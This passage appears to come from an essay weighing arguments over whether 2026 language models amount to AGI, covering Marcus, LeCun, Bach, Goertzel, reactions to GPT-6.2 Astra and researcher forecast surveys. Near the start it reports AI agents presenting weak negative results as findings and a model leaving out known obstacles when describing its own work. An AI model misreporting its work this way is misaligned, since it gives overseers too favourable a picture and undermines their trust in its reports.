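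A more recent experiment compared how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

This evidence suggests a specific weakness, and later results fit it. The agents that wrote the rejected research papers presented weak negative results as findings. Mowshowitz points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its own work. Omitting a known problem isn't necessarily a sign of overconfidence, but in both cases a reader would get too favourable a picture.

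The historical claim in the first step is less well supported. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's measure as an example of the original standard, but it counts only performance, so it doesn't support their own demand to look at the underlying process. They also object to recent definitions based on economically useful work, but the 1997 paper that used the term AGI already defined it by the operations in which a machine could replace human intelligence.

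Their conclusion that benchmarks don't prove AGI is easier to defend than their claim that language models only approximate intelligence statistically. We can't predict which tasks a model will fail just by calling it a statistical approximation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that neural networks can learn symbols during training, and in principle can approximate any function a computer can compute. But even if such a network exists, training may not find it.

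Marcus has made more definite predictions. He has long argued that robust AI needs both neural networks and machinery for manipulating symbols. He wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that pure scaling, meaning more data and computing power alone, had failed to produce AGI. By December 2025 he thought language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers had promised, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

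The ARC-AGI results support part of Marcus's argument. Larger models and more pretraining hardly helped with the grid puzzles, and scores rose only when developers trained models to reason at length. But Marcus also says that models often have trouble outside the kinds of task they trained on, and Astra's results on hidden games are the clearest evidence that this failure isn't general. Astra learned the games even when it couldn't run code, so it apparently didn't need a separate symbolic program for them.

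Results on freelance projects give Marcus more support, since the best agent in July 2026 matched the professional's work on only about one in six. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. This is weaker evidence, because companies may be slow to adopt a capable system and the estimate predates the 2026 models.

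### LeCun on errors and generality

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments, which he has presented in talks since 2023, concerns the way they write one token at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, and a wrong turn can't be undone, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is:

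$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about 37 per cent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts.

This argument's prediction has mostly turned out to be wrong. Reasoning models write very long chains of reasoning and still solve hard problems, often more reliably than models that answer immediately. A model can notice a mistake in its own text and go back to correct it, but the formula assumes that it can't recover from an error. The argument holds better where a single error ruins the result, as in the long Tower of Hanoi puzzles.

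LeCun also argues that a system trained mainly on text can't learn enough about the physical world. Stories and games on a grid provide little evidence either way. A physical task such as the coffee test would be more relevant.

His other objection is that no intelligence is general, including ours. People are good at the problems evolution and upbringing prepared them for, and are hardly aware of the vast range of problems they can't solve. Chollet similarly calls human intelligence specialised. Chen and colleagues accept that this view is coherent but set it aside, saying that general intelligence doesn't require the ability to do everything.

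If LeCun is right, "artificial general intelligence" is a poor name, but we could ask instead whether a machine's abilities are as broad as a person's, and the same experiments would be relevant.

### Bach on efficiency and Goertzel on creativity

Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel were among the researchers who promoted the term AGI before the large companies adopted it. Both told Musser in September 2026 that current systems fall short of AGI, but they gave different reasons.

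Bach argues that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to take in the whole internet, or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason much better. No human meets that standard, so it requires more than human intelligence.

A weaker version of his argument requires only that a machine learn roughly as efficiently as people do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one year. That reply holds if intelligence means skill, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent.

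The factual question is whether models can learn new things from little experience. Astra's efficient play in the hidden games is evidence against Bach's view, but its high running cost supports his complaint about computing power. Neither result shows how efficiently a model could learn a whole job.

Goertzel has been using Astra and says it does only things he could do himself, but faster. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. The first remark is a strange reason to deny that a system is generally intelligent, because a machine that could do everything one AI researcher can do would be remarkably general. Goertzel himself calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

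The missing spark would be a real limit if it meant models can solve problems but can't invent the ideas that make new problems worth posing. Mathematics is a good place to look for this because people can check proofs and trace new concepts in later work. In early December 2026, Mowshowitz described an OpenAI paper that may build new mathematical theory instead of just solving an existing problem. Others disputed this, saying the paper should have cited earlier work. If the ideas came from that work, the paper is weaker evidence against Goertzel.

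Mowshowitz also mentioned a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It came "via Claude" and was written in Lean, a language that lets software check each step, but he had not yet examined it. If the proof holds up, it would be an extraordinary result. It still might not satisfy a critic who says models lack a creative spark, because it could consist of existing ideas combined in a new way. Unless critics say in advance what would count as a creative spark, they could dismiss any discovery on these grounds.

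### Reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra

The November release of GPT-6.2 Astra sharpened the disagreement over how much intelligence matters without judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz said the model had very high intelligence but very low "wisdom", and reported that most feedback was negative. He continued to use Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the new models were very smart but the company had more to do to make them nice to work with.

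OpenAI also classed GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level. So the same model can be good enough at AI research to need extra precautions and still misunderstand an ordinary request. Critics can't easily call such a model incapable, but anyone who defines AGI as a minimum level of ability across nearly all tasks has to explain the misunderstandings.

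User reviews are weak evidence about ability, because people may dislike a model's manner or use it for only a few kinds of work. A fairer test would give the same vague requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and to human assistants, and count how often each did what the person wanted.

### How far off do people think AGI is?

Company leaders have given some of the earliest dates. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI surpassing human intelligence could come as early as 2026. Fortune (2025) contrasted his forecast with the doubts of many researchers. Later that year he expected systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In the spring of 2026 Brockman estimated that general intelligence was a couple of years away, and about five months later he said that OpenAI had reached it.

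Those predictions use different definitions, and the people who made them have a financial interest in AI. Sceptics also have reputations at stake if language models reach AGI. Marcus, for example, has argued for more than two decades against relying on neural networks alone.

A survey by the research group AI Impacts avoids some of these problems. In late 2023, the group surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It asked them about two milestones.

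| Milestone | Year by which researchers gave a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Machines can be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. But the researchers' combined forecasts differed by 69 years depending on whether the question mentioned tasks or occupations. The wording of a question about AGI can evidently affect forecasts as much as what the researchers know about AI.

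Both milestones are also much more demanding than Brockman's definition, because they include physical work and require machines to be cheaper than people. Someone could consistently believe that Astra meets his definition and that machines won't be able to replace every worker until the next century.

Researchers' forecasts had been moving earlier even before reasoning models appeared. The date by which they expected AI to be able to do every task was 13 years sooner than in a similar survey a year before. Such a large shift suggests that they were reacting strongly to recent progress, and the survey can't show how they would answer after seeing the models of 2026.
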